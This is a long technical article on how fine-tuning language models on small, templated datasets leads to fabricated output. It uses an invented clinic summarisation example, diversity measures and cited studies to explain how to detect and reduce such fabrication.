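# Fine-tuning language models on small, templated datasets: how it leads to fabricated output and how to detect it

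## What small, templated fine-tuning is and what counts as fabrication

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of prompt and answer pairs. Teams use it to make a general model do one narrow job in a fixed way, such as filling in a form or summarising a report. The set often has only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and many teams build it by putting different content into a handful of standard prompts. A model tuned like this usually follows the format well, but it may fill it with fabrications, which are specific statements that neither its input nor the facts support.

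A developer described the pattern in *Finetuning Causes Hallucination*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The developer's application took the transcript of an audio recording and filled in a record in JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. The application first used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made small mistakes, such as missing certain abbreviations and not treating DNR ("do not resuscitate") as a code status. So the developer fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 30 transcripts, each paired with its JSON record. The tuned model made fewer small mistakes and always got the structure right, but it invented content more often.

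This anecdote is weak evidence. The developer gives no counts and compares a tuned GPT-4o mini with an untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the change of model may explain part of the difference. The tuning may also have contributed little to the perfect structure, because the developer was already using structured outputs, an OpenAI feature that forces output into a given schema. There are also controlled measurements. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found that the rate of invented currency figures in financial summaries rose from 5.4% to 82.5% after they tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 synthetic examples.

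### Why teams tune on so little data, and where they do it

A dataset of thirty examples falls within what vendors allow. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and recommends starting with 50 good ones. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises at least 100 to 500. A team with a thousand examples has more than enough by these standards.

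Teams keep fine-tuning datasets small mostly because expert labels are expensive. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SynthAVE* that a reliable model for online shopping needs hundreds of labelled examples for every combination of product category, attribute and language, which adds up to millions of annotations. Teams usually have a larger model write the labels instead. OpenAI's guide describes this as a routine procedure in which developers refine a prompt for a large model, keep the responses that meet their criteria, and tune a smaller, cheaper model on them.

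Privacy is another reason to use small models in medicine. Clinical notes contain protected health information, and *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) notes that sending them to an outside cloud depends on institutional review, contracts and regulatory compliance. A small model on the hospital's own machines avoids much of that. In *SHIELD* (2026), a project on removing identifying details from records, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled about 13,000 notes, and the researchers used those labels to train small tagging models that can run behind a hospital firewall. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) similarly trained a text-generating model, Qwen2.5-7B, but on far more data. It used ten batches of roughly 11,700 automatically generated case descriptions, mixed with expert-curated material.

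OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service used in the forum anecdote. It stopped admitting new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new tuning jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. GPT-4o mini and its tuned versions go offline on 14 January 2027. Other vendors still offer tuning, and some have expanded it. Google Cloud tunes its closed Gemini models (the example in its guide uses Gemini 3.5 Flash), and its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists more than twenty models with downloadable weights, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8 27B. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Qwen3.5 models* (2026) announced tuning for three sizes of Qwen3.5, between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Tinker, a tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, covers models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters,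 according to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). A clinic that tunes a model for privacy would still send its training data to the vendor with any of these services, whatever the vendor promises about its use. Tuning an open model in-house avoids this.

### An invented clinic

The following invented example is also used in later sections. A clinic wants to turn visit notes into short structured summaries. Its engineers fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. Every prompt follows one of four templates. A template is fixed text with slots that each example fills differently, and here the slot holds the visit note.

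| Prompt template | Examples |
|---|---|
| A: "Summarise this visit note: [note]" | 700 |
| B: "Write a structured summary of the following visit: [note]" | 200 |
| C: "Extract complaint, diagnosis, medication and follow-up from: [note]" | 80 |
| D: "Turn this note into a handover summary: [note]" | 20 |

The target, the answer an example trains the model to give, has its own template of four field names (complaint, diagnosis, medication, follow-up), each followed by a slot.

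Templates like these are easy to find in real training material. OpenAI's guide illustrates its file format with ten training examples that all ask "What is the weather in" some American city. Each target is a call to a weather function, with slots for the city and the temperature unit. The city comes from the prompt, but the unit is always Celsius even though no prompt mentions one. This is harmless in a formatting demonstration, but it shows how a target can contain information that the prompt didn't supply.

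Clinicians wrote 200 of the clinic's 1,000 targets, and a larger model wrote the other 800. Gold labels are made or checked by qualified people. Silver labels come from a model or another automatic procedure without full human checking. The term "silver" describes how a label was produced and doesn't establish how accurate it is. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of their labels are correct but still call them silver because no human had inspected 86% of the samples. Silver data can also be the better choice for training. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which extracts patient histories from mental health records, five models all scored higher against clinician-verified answers when tuned on a large silver dataset than when tuned on the much scarcer gold data alone.

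The wider term "synthetic data" covers any example in which a model or a program wrote the prompt, the answer or both. In the clinic's 800 silver examples, the answers are synthetic but the visit notes are real. The clinic also has a held-out set of another 400 notes with clinicians' labels, which it keeps out of training and uses only for testing.

### What the training does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind discussed throughout, adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of the target become more probable. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, gives the quantity that training minimises. With the prompt written as *x* and the target as the tokens *y₁* to *y_T*, it is

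L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the model's weights. A target token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to this loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the surprising tokens push hardest on the weights. For prompt and answer pairs the library by default counts only the answer's tokens.

The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or follows from the prompt. Suppose a visit note mentions no follow-up appointment, but the silver target reads "Follow-up: two weeks". Training on that example makes "two weeks" more probable after "Follow-up:", just as it would if the note had mentioned the appointment.

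An epoch is one complete pass over the training examples. If the clinic processes ten examples per update, an epoch takes 100 updates, and most teams run more than one epoch. Repeating a small dataset risks overfitting, which OpenAI's guide describes as a model improving early on and then memorising the dataset instead of learning something general. The usual symptom is that loss keeps falling on the training examples while rising on held-out ones. Tuning services therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, so that a team can go back to an earlier one.

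Training can change all of the model's weights (full fine-tuning) or only a small addition to them. The most common method of the second kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* writes it as

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, which stays frozen. B and A are thin matrices that training adjusts, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank), and α is a constant that scales what they add to W. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size in an 8-billion-parameter model, holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

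LoRA saves a lot of memory. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. The lab also found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but it measured performance by loss. Two models with equal loss may fabricate at different rates, so this finding doesn't establish that the two methods are equally safe.

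A decoding strategy turns a trained model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a temperature setting sharpens the distribution (below 1) or flattens it (above 1). *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists the decoding strategy among the causes of fabrication, and a reply in the forum thread suggested that a high temperature might be making the problem worse.

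Lowering the temperature does not reliably prevent fabrication. For a note without a follow-up date, a tuned model might assign probabilities of 0.6 to "two weeks", 0.3 to "not stated" and 0.1 to "one month" (treating each phrase as a single token). Sampling at temperature 1 then produces an invented date 70% of the time. At temperature 0.5 this rises to 80%, and greedy decoding invents a date every time. Lower temperatures help only when the correct answer is already the most probable one, and training may have changed which answer that is.

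### Two kinds of fabrication

A note might read, in full: "Cough and runny nose for four days. Impression: URI. Ibuprofen 400 mg as needed." URI stands for upper respiratory infection. A tuned model might produce any of these lines.

| Line in the summary | Relation to the note |
|---|---|
| Medication: ibuprofen 400 mg as needed | Stated in the note |
| Medication: ibuprofen 800 mg as needed | Contradicts the note |
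| Follow-up: two weeks | Absent from the note |
| Diagnosis: urinary tract infection | Misreads an abbreviation |

The first line is grounded, meaning that a reader can trace it to the input, but the second and third are not. The third may be true, if the clinician told the patient to come back in two weeks and never wrote it down, but a reader couldn't confirm that from the note. For a task like this the note is the only evidence, so a specific statement it doesn't support counts as fabrication. Scarinci and colleagues make the same distinction with a product listing for a laptop stand in a silver finish. The colour "silver" is correct, "black" is incorrect, and a weight of 1.2 kg is "unknown" because the listing gives no weight.

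The fourth line is also a different kind of error, because a reader can see that it contradicts the note only by knowing what URI means, which the note does not explain. The model has to supply that knowledge from its original training. Many tasks depend entirely on such knowledge. A question such as "What is the capital of France?" comes with no document to check the answer against, and a wrong answer is a false claim about the world.

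Researchers often call the first kind a failure of faithfulness and the second a failure of factuality. Under the definitions in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), an output can be unfaithful but true, or faithful to a source that is itself mistaken. The terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination are used less consistently. In the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one adds something that the source cannot verify, which makes the 1.2 kg extrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) instead classes anything unsupported by the information provided with the question as intrinsic, which makes the 1.2 kg intrinsic. It is therefore safer to check what each study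 compared the output with than to rely on these terms.

Some studies of fine-tuning narrow the second kind further. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, count only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before tuning, and they find that training on new facts makes these errors more common. This definition suits a study of what a model loses in tuning, but it is too narrow for a clinic that has to answer for every error in its summaries, including those the model already made before tuning.

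The two kinds also need different tests. A checker can find ungrounded statements by comparing the output with the input. Finding false statements about the world requires a trusted outside reference, and attributing them to tuning also requires the base model's answers to the same questions. Li and Liu's figures cover ungrounded statements and those of Kaplan and colleagues cover false statements about the world, so a training method that helps in one study may not reduce the errors measured in the other.

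## Measuring how varied the prompts are and how much variety is needed

Before training, the clinic can check how varied its 1,000 prompts are. A model can learn to ignore whatever stays the same across its training prompts, and it may then give its usual answer to a prompt that asks for something else.

Prompts can vary in wording, task and input. Templates A and B word the same request differently. A prompt asking for the patient's allergies would add a new task, and notes from another department would vary the input. Researchers have found that each kind of variation has different effects, so a team should measure them separately.

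### Counting templates and slot values

The simplest way to measure variety is to count the templates. A team that built its own dataset already has a list of them. Other teams can replace the text that fills each slot with a placeholder and count the distinct strings that remain. Replacing every visit note in the clinic's prompts with "[note]" leaves four distinct strings.

Four overstates the variety, because template A accounts for 700 prompts and template D for only 20. The effective number of templates corrects for this. It is the exponential of the entropy of the template shares:

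N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of prompts that use template i.

| Template | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.202 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.078 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.852 |

The entropy is about 0.85 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and exp(0.85) is about 2.3, so the clinic's prompts are as varied as a set with about 2.3 equally common templates. If each template had 250 prompts, this effective number would be exactly 4. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, as Friedman and Dieng note in *The Vendi Score* (2022).

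The largest single share is also worth reporting. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a synthetic collection of about 1.08 billion instructions built from 4.3 million templates. No template produced more than 0.09% of them, whereas the clinic's largest share is 70%. A small project doesn't need to match a collection meant for pre-training, but the comparison shows how concentrated the clinic's set is.

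A template count misses how similar the templates are. A and B count as two, although they ask for almost the same thing. The count also leaves out the slots, which the team should count next. Suppose the follow-up slot in the clinic's targets has eleven distinct values, but "two weeks" fills it in 600 examples and the other ten fill it in 40 each. The same formula gives an effective number of about 4.9.

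Counting distinct values works well for short slots like that one but is nearly useless for the visit notes, since almost any two notes differ somewhere. For long inputs, the clinic can instead count properties such as the department, the main complaint, and whether the note mentions a follow-up.

### Finding near-duplicates, repeated grammar and similar meanings

A clinician may copy last month's note and change only the date, which produces two distinct strings with almost the same content. Scoring how much text each pair of notes shares reveals these near-duplicates. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) presents *diversity*, a software package that includes several such overlap scores. The scores are more accurate when the templates are removed first, because the shared template wording makes every pair look more alike than it is.

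The computation needed for pairwise comparison grows quickly. A thousand notes make 499,500 pairs, and ten thousand make about 50 million. A faster check in the same package compresses all the text with gzip, a standard compression program, and measures how much it shrinks. Repetitive text shrinks more, but the compression ratio doesn't identify which notes are repetitive. Neither method detects when two notes describe the same case in different words.

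Counting repeated phrases can reveal a stock opening that nobody planned. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) lists the most frequent four-word phrases in two sets of synthetic stories. "Once upon a time" appears in 59% of the stories in one set, TinyStories. The most common phrase in the other set, SimpleStories, is "took a deep breath", which appears in 7.5% of the stories.

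Prompts can share a grammatical structure even when they have no words in common. "Summarise this visit note" and "Describe that clinic letter", for example, both run verb, determiner, noun, noun. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) call frequent sequences like this syntactic templates. They found that 76% of the templates in model-written text also occur in pre-training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. This gives the clinic a reason to check its 800 silver targets for templates as well as its prompts. A useful summary is the template rate, the share of texts that contain at least one template.

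Part-of-speech sequences don't capture meaning, so "Summarise this visit note" and "Delete this visit note" have the same sequence. A team with several subject areas should also check each area separately, because models can learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a subject, as Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*.

The last measurement compares texts by meaning, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score turns the similarities between embeddings into an effective number. It divides the matrix of similarities between all *n* texts by *n*, then applies the entropy formula above, with the eigenvalues of the result replacing the template shares. The score runs from 1, when all texts are identical, to *n*, when they are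 completely dissimilar. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) interprets a score of *v* to mean that a set is as diverse as *v* completely dissimilar samples.

For the clinic's templates, the score equals the earlier 2.3 if prompts with the same template have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0. If prompts from A instead have a similarity of 0.8 to prompts from B, the eigenvalues change from 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.84, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.02, and the score falls to about 1.8. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of texts, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), but this is not a problem for a thousand texts.

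If the clinic measures embedding spread on whole prompts, the long notes will dominate the result, and four templates with a thousand varied notes will look very diverse. It should embed the templates and the notes separately. The choice of measure also matters. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares 11 measures by how well they track the performance of tuned models, then proposes a new one, NovelSum, which reaches a correlation of 0.97. That result concerns overall performance in general instruction tuning, so it doesn't show that NovelSum would predict fabrication in a clinical summariser.

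### How many instructions a model needs

None of these measurements comes with a threshold for how much variety is enough. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) looked for one using a toy task in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. Each example contained a replacement rule and a string of letters, and the model had to apply the rule to the first match in the string. For instance, the rule aa → bac turns caaba into cbacba.

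Researchers trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on a million examples each, varying only the number of different rules the examples covered. Each rule had 10,000 examples when there were 100 rules, but only ten when there were 100,000. They then tested the models on 100,000 examples with rules the models had never seen.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised to new ones, however many examples of each rule they had, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change came abruptly, near 400 rules.

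The researchers then added cases in which the rule didn't match anything, so the correct answer was the original string. Models trained on few rules now copied every string unchanged. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), a fuller account by the same researchers, explains this with arithmetic. In a set of 100,000 examples with 100 rules and 10% non-matching cases, copying is the right answer 10,000 times, while each rule has only about 900 examples of a replacement. With around 400 rules or more, the models handled both kinds of case, and the share of non-matching cases (between 10% and 50%) made little difference.

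A clinic's model might similarly default to the most common answer in its training data. Its summaries would then omit information if that answer is "not stated", or include invented appointments if it is "two weeks". Zhang and colleagues did not test anything like this, but the possibility is a good reason to check the most common value in each slot of the targets.

When a few rules took up most of the examples, accuracy fell steeply for models trained on 1,000 rules but only slightly for those trained on 10,000 or more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rarest rules then appear too seldom to be learned, which leaves the model with fewer than 500 usable ones. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because training worked with only a handful of examples per rule when they were spread evenly. The dominance of a few rules seems to do harm in itself. A raw count of rules is misleading when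 their shares are very unequal, so the clinic should use the effective number.

Training on many rules was also not enough when they were all of one type. In one experiment, every training rule used letters in long repeats, such as aaabbbccc. In others, the rules used repeated blocks or mirrored patterns. Models trained on one type scored zero on rules with looser patterns, and combining repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help. Models trained on all three types still failed with 500 rules but reached high accuracy with 5,000.

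Zhang and colleagues also held the number of rules fixed and varied how many times the text to be replaced occurred in each training string. They then tested on strings with 1 to 20 occurrences.

| Occurrences in the training strings | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always 10 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixed: 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.00 |

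Compared with strings that always had one occurrence, varied inputs more than doubled accuracy at 1,000 rules and improved the models that otherwise failed at 500. They didn't help at 200 rules. In this task, varied inputs could make up for having somewhat fewer instructions, but not for having very few.

To see whether the pattern holds for a pre-trained model, the researchers tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 40,000 examples. Such a model can already replace strings, so they made it replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters, using a key given in the instruction. When trained on few instructions, the model solved only the cases where copying was correct. More instructions improved the results here too. At 9,000 instructions, discarding half of the data evenly did no harm, but discarding half unevenly hurt generalisation.

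The figure of 400 is not a target for the clinic because it comes from small models that started with no knowledge of language, whereas the clinic's base model can already follow a new instruction reasonably well. Every rule in the toy task also uses the same prompt format. In the clinic's terms, the rules are slot values within one template, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many templates to write. It also measured accuracy on unseen instructions, which could improve while the model fabricates just as often.

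### Adding other tasks

Zhang, Wang and Charton's follow-up, *ONLY-IF* (2024), moves to realistic fine-tuning and distinguishes specialist models, which have to do one kind of work well, from generalists, which have to do many. For the specialist case, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B to write code and replaced some of the coding examples with ones from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They scored each model by the average percentage of problems it solved on the first attempt across four coding benchmarks.

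| Coding examples | General examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 66.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

Training on a set with 10% general data gave a slightly higher score than training on a code-only set almost four times as large. With 25% general data, most of the benefit was gone. Results were similar for CodeQwen-7B, a second coding model, which scored 65.4 with code alone, 68.1 with 10% Alpaca data and 66.0 with 20%.

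Scores for the 75,000-example mixtures differed only slightly, ranging from 65.9 to 68.4, and one mixture did worse than pure code. The experiment supports trying a modest amount of outside data, but it doesn't show what proportion is best for other work.

The generalist results show a larger gain from broader data, but most of it came from a single benchmark that tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions. Mistral-7B averaged 39.1 across a range of benchmarks after tuning on 20,000 examples of mathematics, coding and reasoning, and 44.9 when OpenOrca, a broader set, supplied half of the examples. Quadrupling the original data to 80,000 examples raised the average only to 41.7. Mixing in OpenOrca raised the score on the instruction benchmark from 25.3 to 43.9. Without that benchmark, the average rose from 47.3 to 49.0.

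Newer evidence on adding tasks is mixed. *Forge* (2026) reports 53.6 on unfamiliar benchmarks after training on ten tasks and 53.0 after training on three, with less than a third as much data per task. That gap is small, and *Forge* used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts instead of showing it target answers. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026), models trained on 62 tasks did worse than models trained on 52, solving 20.7% of held-out problems within 64 attempts compared with 22.1%.

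### Rewording one instruction

The easiest way to add variety to templated data is to reword the prompts. Several recent studies have tested the effect of this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 3,981 examples from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every prompt used the same template, which named the moves up, down, left and right. The Qwen model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles. When the prompt gave the moves new names, such as 1 for up, the model solved none. It kept answering with the old names, and its success rate was 93% when the researchers scored its answers by those names.

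They then gave the four moves random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. The new model solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with unfamiliar names. The Llama model improved in the same way.

Training on a single prompt did little harm to other models. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 examples per model, all with the same instruction. Choi then tested each model with ten paraphrases of the instruction and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the model's ranking score across them. Tuning under one instruction changed sensitivity as follows.

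| Model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 |

The ranking scores also improved. With a second, more detailed training instruction, the two smaller models gained about as much stability as with the first, but the 8B model's sensitivity rose to 0.019. Neither instruction produced a statistically reliable change in the 8B model, but the difference between the two instructions was statistically reliable.

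*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 models that learned to draw random numbers from a stated distribution. All their training prompts followed one template. On reworded prompts, each tuned model's highest error was lower than its base model's lowest error.

The results probably disagree because the tests changed different things. Choi's paraphrases kept the task and the two permitted answers the same, so a model that ignored the instruction could still answer correctly. In Lin and colleagues' puzzles, the new wording changed which answer was correct, so a model had to read it. A team that only needs its model to tolerate paraphrases may manage with one template. If users can change the request itself, for example by asking for the medication only, the training prompts have to include such changes, with targets that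 reflect them.

Training on several templates can still help with plain paraphrases, at least in small models. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets, using either one template or all available templates per dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks. They scored the overlap between each answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1. Using all templates instead of one raised the score under the least favourable wording from 0.21 to 0.36 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.31 to 0.45 for Qwen3-0.6B.

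Their multi-template runs showed each example once per template, so they also involved more training. To control for this, the researchers trained the single-template versions of the two small models for five epochs. Those versions reached only 0.24 and 0.35, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

Shuffling all the templates together did not always help. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest score fell from 0.52 to 0.46, while the average hardly changed. Across all the methods the researchers tried, the gap between the best and worst wording remained large, at 40% to 57% of performance.

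Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compares using one, two, three and about five or six templates per dataset on the two small models. Results generally improved with each increase, but by less each time, and Llama 3.2 1B did better with two templates than with three because the third was poor. Searching for a single excellent template didn't work as a substitute for using several. No single-template run matched the runs with all the templates, and the best template for one model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of datasets.

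### More templates or more examples per template

The clinic can put an existing note into another template in a moment, but a new note needs a new label. The easiest improvement is therefore to spread the current notes evenly across the four templates, which raises the effective number of templates from 2.3 to 4 without any labelling.

It should first check that each target still answers the new wording. Template D asks for a handover summary, and a colleague taking over the patient might expect more than four fields in one. If the target is the same whatever the prompt requests, adding template D teaches the model to ignore the request.

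The clinic could also put each note into all four templates, as Sadrieh and Štefánik did with their examples. This quadruples the dataset but adds no new answers. If a silver target contains an invented follow-up date, the model trains on that date four times per epoch. Giving each note one template, chosen at random, avoids this repetition.

Once the clinic has a handful of balanced templates, further rewording probably helps little, and its time is better spent adding new notes or requests that need different answers. This judgement draws on several separate experiments, none of which measured fabrication or compared extra templates with extra labelled examples on a clinical task.

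There is also a good case for a single template if the clinic's software sends every note with the wording of template A and no user ever types a request. Robustness to other wordings then has no value, and training for it can reduce performance. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model's success fell from 98% to 91% on ordinary puzzles and from 64% to 53% on larger ones when the names of the moves varied. In a card game they also tested, varied prompts improved ordinary performance. The drop in Llama 3.1 8B's lowest score also suggests that variety can reduce performance.

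To check whether its deployment is that narrow, the clinic can log a few weeks of real prompts and run the same counts on them. If nearly all of them use template A, the clinic can train on template A alone. It will still need varied notes, including notes from every department that will use the system and notes that mention no diagnosis, medication or follow-up.

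## How a model learns to answer the template instead of the question

Varied notes help only if the model can lower its training loss by using them. In templated data, most of each target is the same every time, so the model can eliminate most of the loss before it learns to use the note.

### How a low average loss hides guessing

Suppose one of the clinic's targets has 60 tokens. Of these, 54 are field names, punctuation and stock wording that are identical in every target, and the other 6 fill the slots. Partway through training, the fixed tokens have a loss of 0.01 each, so the model predicts them almost perfectly. The slot tokens have a loss of 2.0 each, so the model gives the right token a probability of about 14%.

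| Part of the target | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 54 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.01 |
| Slots | 6 | 2.00 | 12.00 | 7.39 |
| Whole target | 60 | 0.21 | 12.54 | 1.23 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. Training software usually shows only the figures for the whole target, and a perplexity of 1.23 looks close to perfect.

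A falling loss curve can mislead in the same way. If the fixed tokens had started at a loss of 1.0 and the slot tokens at 2.0, the mean would have fallen 81%, from 1.10 to 0.21, with no improvement on the slot tokens.

The clinic should therefore report slot loss on the held-out set separately, with one figure for each field. Its targets have fixed field names, so a short script can mark which tokens belong to which slot.

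Each figure needs a baseline because a model can lower its slot loss without using the note, by learning how often each value occurs. In the earlier example, where "two weeks" fills the follow-up slot in 60% of targets, the entropy of the slot's values is 1.59. If the values occur in the same proportions in the held-out notes, a model that has learned only those proportions will have an average loss of 1.59 per value, summed over the value's tokens. A follow-up loss near 1.59 therefore suggests that the model is guessing from those proportions, even if its average loss over the whole target is low.

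Separating fixed text from slots is harder when the targets are freer prose. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2024) automates this separation for data that teaches models to plan and use software tools. The method takes 1% of the examples, shuffles the answers so that each prompt has another prompt's answer, and tunes a model on the result. The model can then learn only what the answers have in common. The method classifies a token as boilerplate if its loss falls after this training, and as specific to its example otherwise. It misclassified fewer than 3% of formatting tokens, whose correct class is obvious.

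The method wrongly classed part of a function's name as boilerplate, probably because many function names contained the same words, as the researchers suggest. It might also class "two weeks" as boilerplate because the phrase is so common in the clinic's targets. The slot loss would then exclude the most suspicious value. Marking slots by position avoids this.

Ye and colleagues also used the split to give the example-specific tokens more weight in training, which raised Llama 3 8B's average score on four tool-use benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3. They didn't measure fabrication. The extra weight would also train the model more strongly to produce any invented values among those tokens, so the clinic should use the split for reporting before it considers changing the loss.

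For a more direct test, the clinic can also shuffle the held-out notes and compare the loss on each target after its own note with the loss after another patient's note. If the loss on the follow-up slot hardly changes, the model isn't using the note to fill that slot.

### What the loss teaches when a fact is missing

The slots account for 96% of the remaining loss in the example above, so further training mostly changes how the model fills them. The model can lower this loss by reading the note when it contains the answer, but when it doesn't, training rewards some other behaviour. The argument that follows is a derivation, not an experimental result.

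Take all the training notes that contain no follow-up date, and suppose that their targets fill the slot anyway. Let *f_v* be the share of these targets with the value *v*, and let *q_v* be the probability that the model gives to *v* after such a note. The average loss on the slot is

L(q) = −Σᵥ f_v ln q_v = H(f) + KL(f ‖ q)

H(f) is the entropy of the training shares, which the model can't change. KL(f ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those shares. It is zero when *q* equals *f* and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the slot's distribution in the training data.

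Suppose that 250 of the clinic's notes have no follow-up date, and that the target is "two weeks" for 150 of them and each of the ten other values for 10. A model that reaches the minimum training loss, sampled at temperature 1, gives "two weeks" for 60% of such notes and another invented date for the rest. With greedy decoding, it gives "two weeks" every time. It never outputs "not stated", because no target contained it.

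The same formula gives the share of corrected targets needed to change this. If the clinic replaces a randomly chosen share *s* of the 250 targets with "not stated", the share of "two weeks" falls to 0.6(1 − s). "Not stated" becomes the most common value only when *s* exceeds 37.5%. With a third of the targets corrected, the model would still produce an invented date for all of these notes under greedy decoding.

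The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- Nothing else in the note predicts the value. If orthopaedic patients usually come back after six weeks, the model will learn to print "six weeks" for orthopaedic notes. Such a guess is more plausible and harder to catch.
- Training reaches the minimum. A short run starts from the pre-training prior and may stop while the model's probabilities are still a mixture of that prior and the training shares.
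- The model learns shares instead of memorising single examples. Memorisation can push the training loss below H(f), but it supplies no answer for a new note. (Full fine-tuning can also lead to phrases borrowed from training examples, which a later section covers.)
- Each value is a single token. If "two weeks" has a share of 40% and "one week" and "one month" have 30% each, greedy decoding starts with "one", because 60% of the values begin that way. It then prints one of the less common values.
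- The training set contains notes without the fact. If every training note gave a follow-up date, the loss puts no constraint on what the model does when the date is missing.

Two sets of experiments come close to testing the result. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) derived the same minimum for questions whose answers the model doesn't know, and called it a "blind guess". They tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, using two training sets. In the first, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the correct letter for every unfamiliar question was B or C, equally often. Both tuned models gave high probability to the right letter on new questions about familiar subjects. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached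 an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

Kang and colleagues also used "I don't know" as a training target for some questions in TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. When they assigned this target to unfamiliar questions, the tuned model answered "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned it to the same number of questions at random, the model's answers didn't depend on familiarity. By analogy, the clinic should use "not stated" as the target for notes that lack the fact, because scattering it over the dataset would teach the model only how often to output it. The analogy is untested, since the experiment covered facts missing from the model's knowledge, not from its input.

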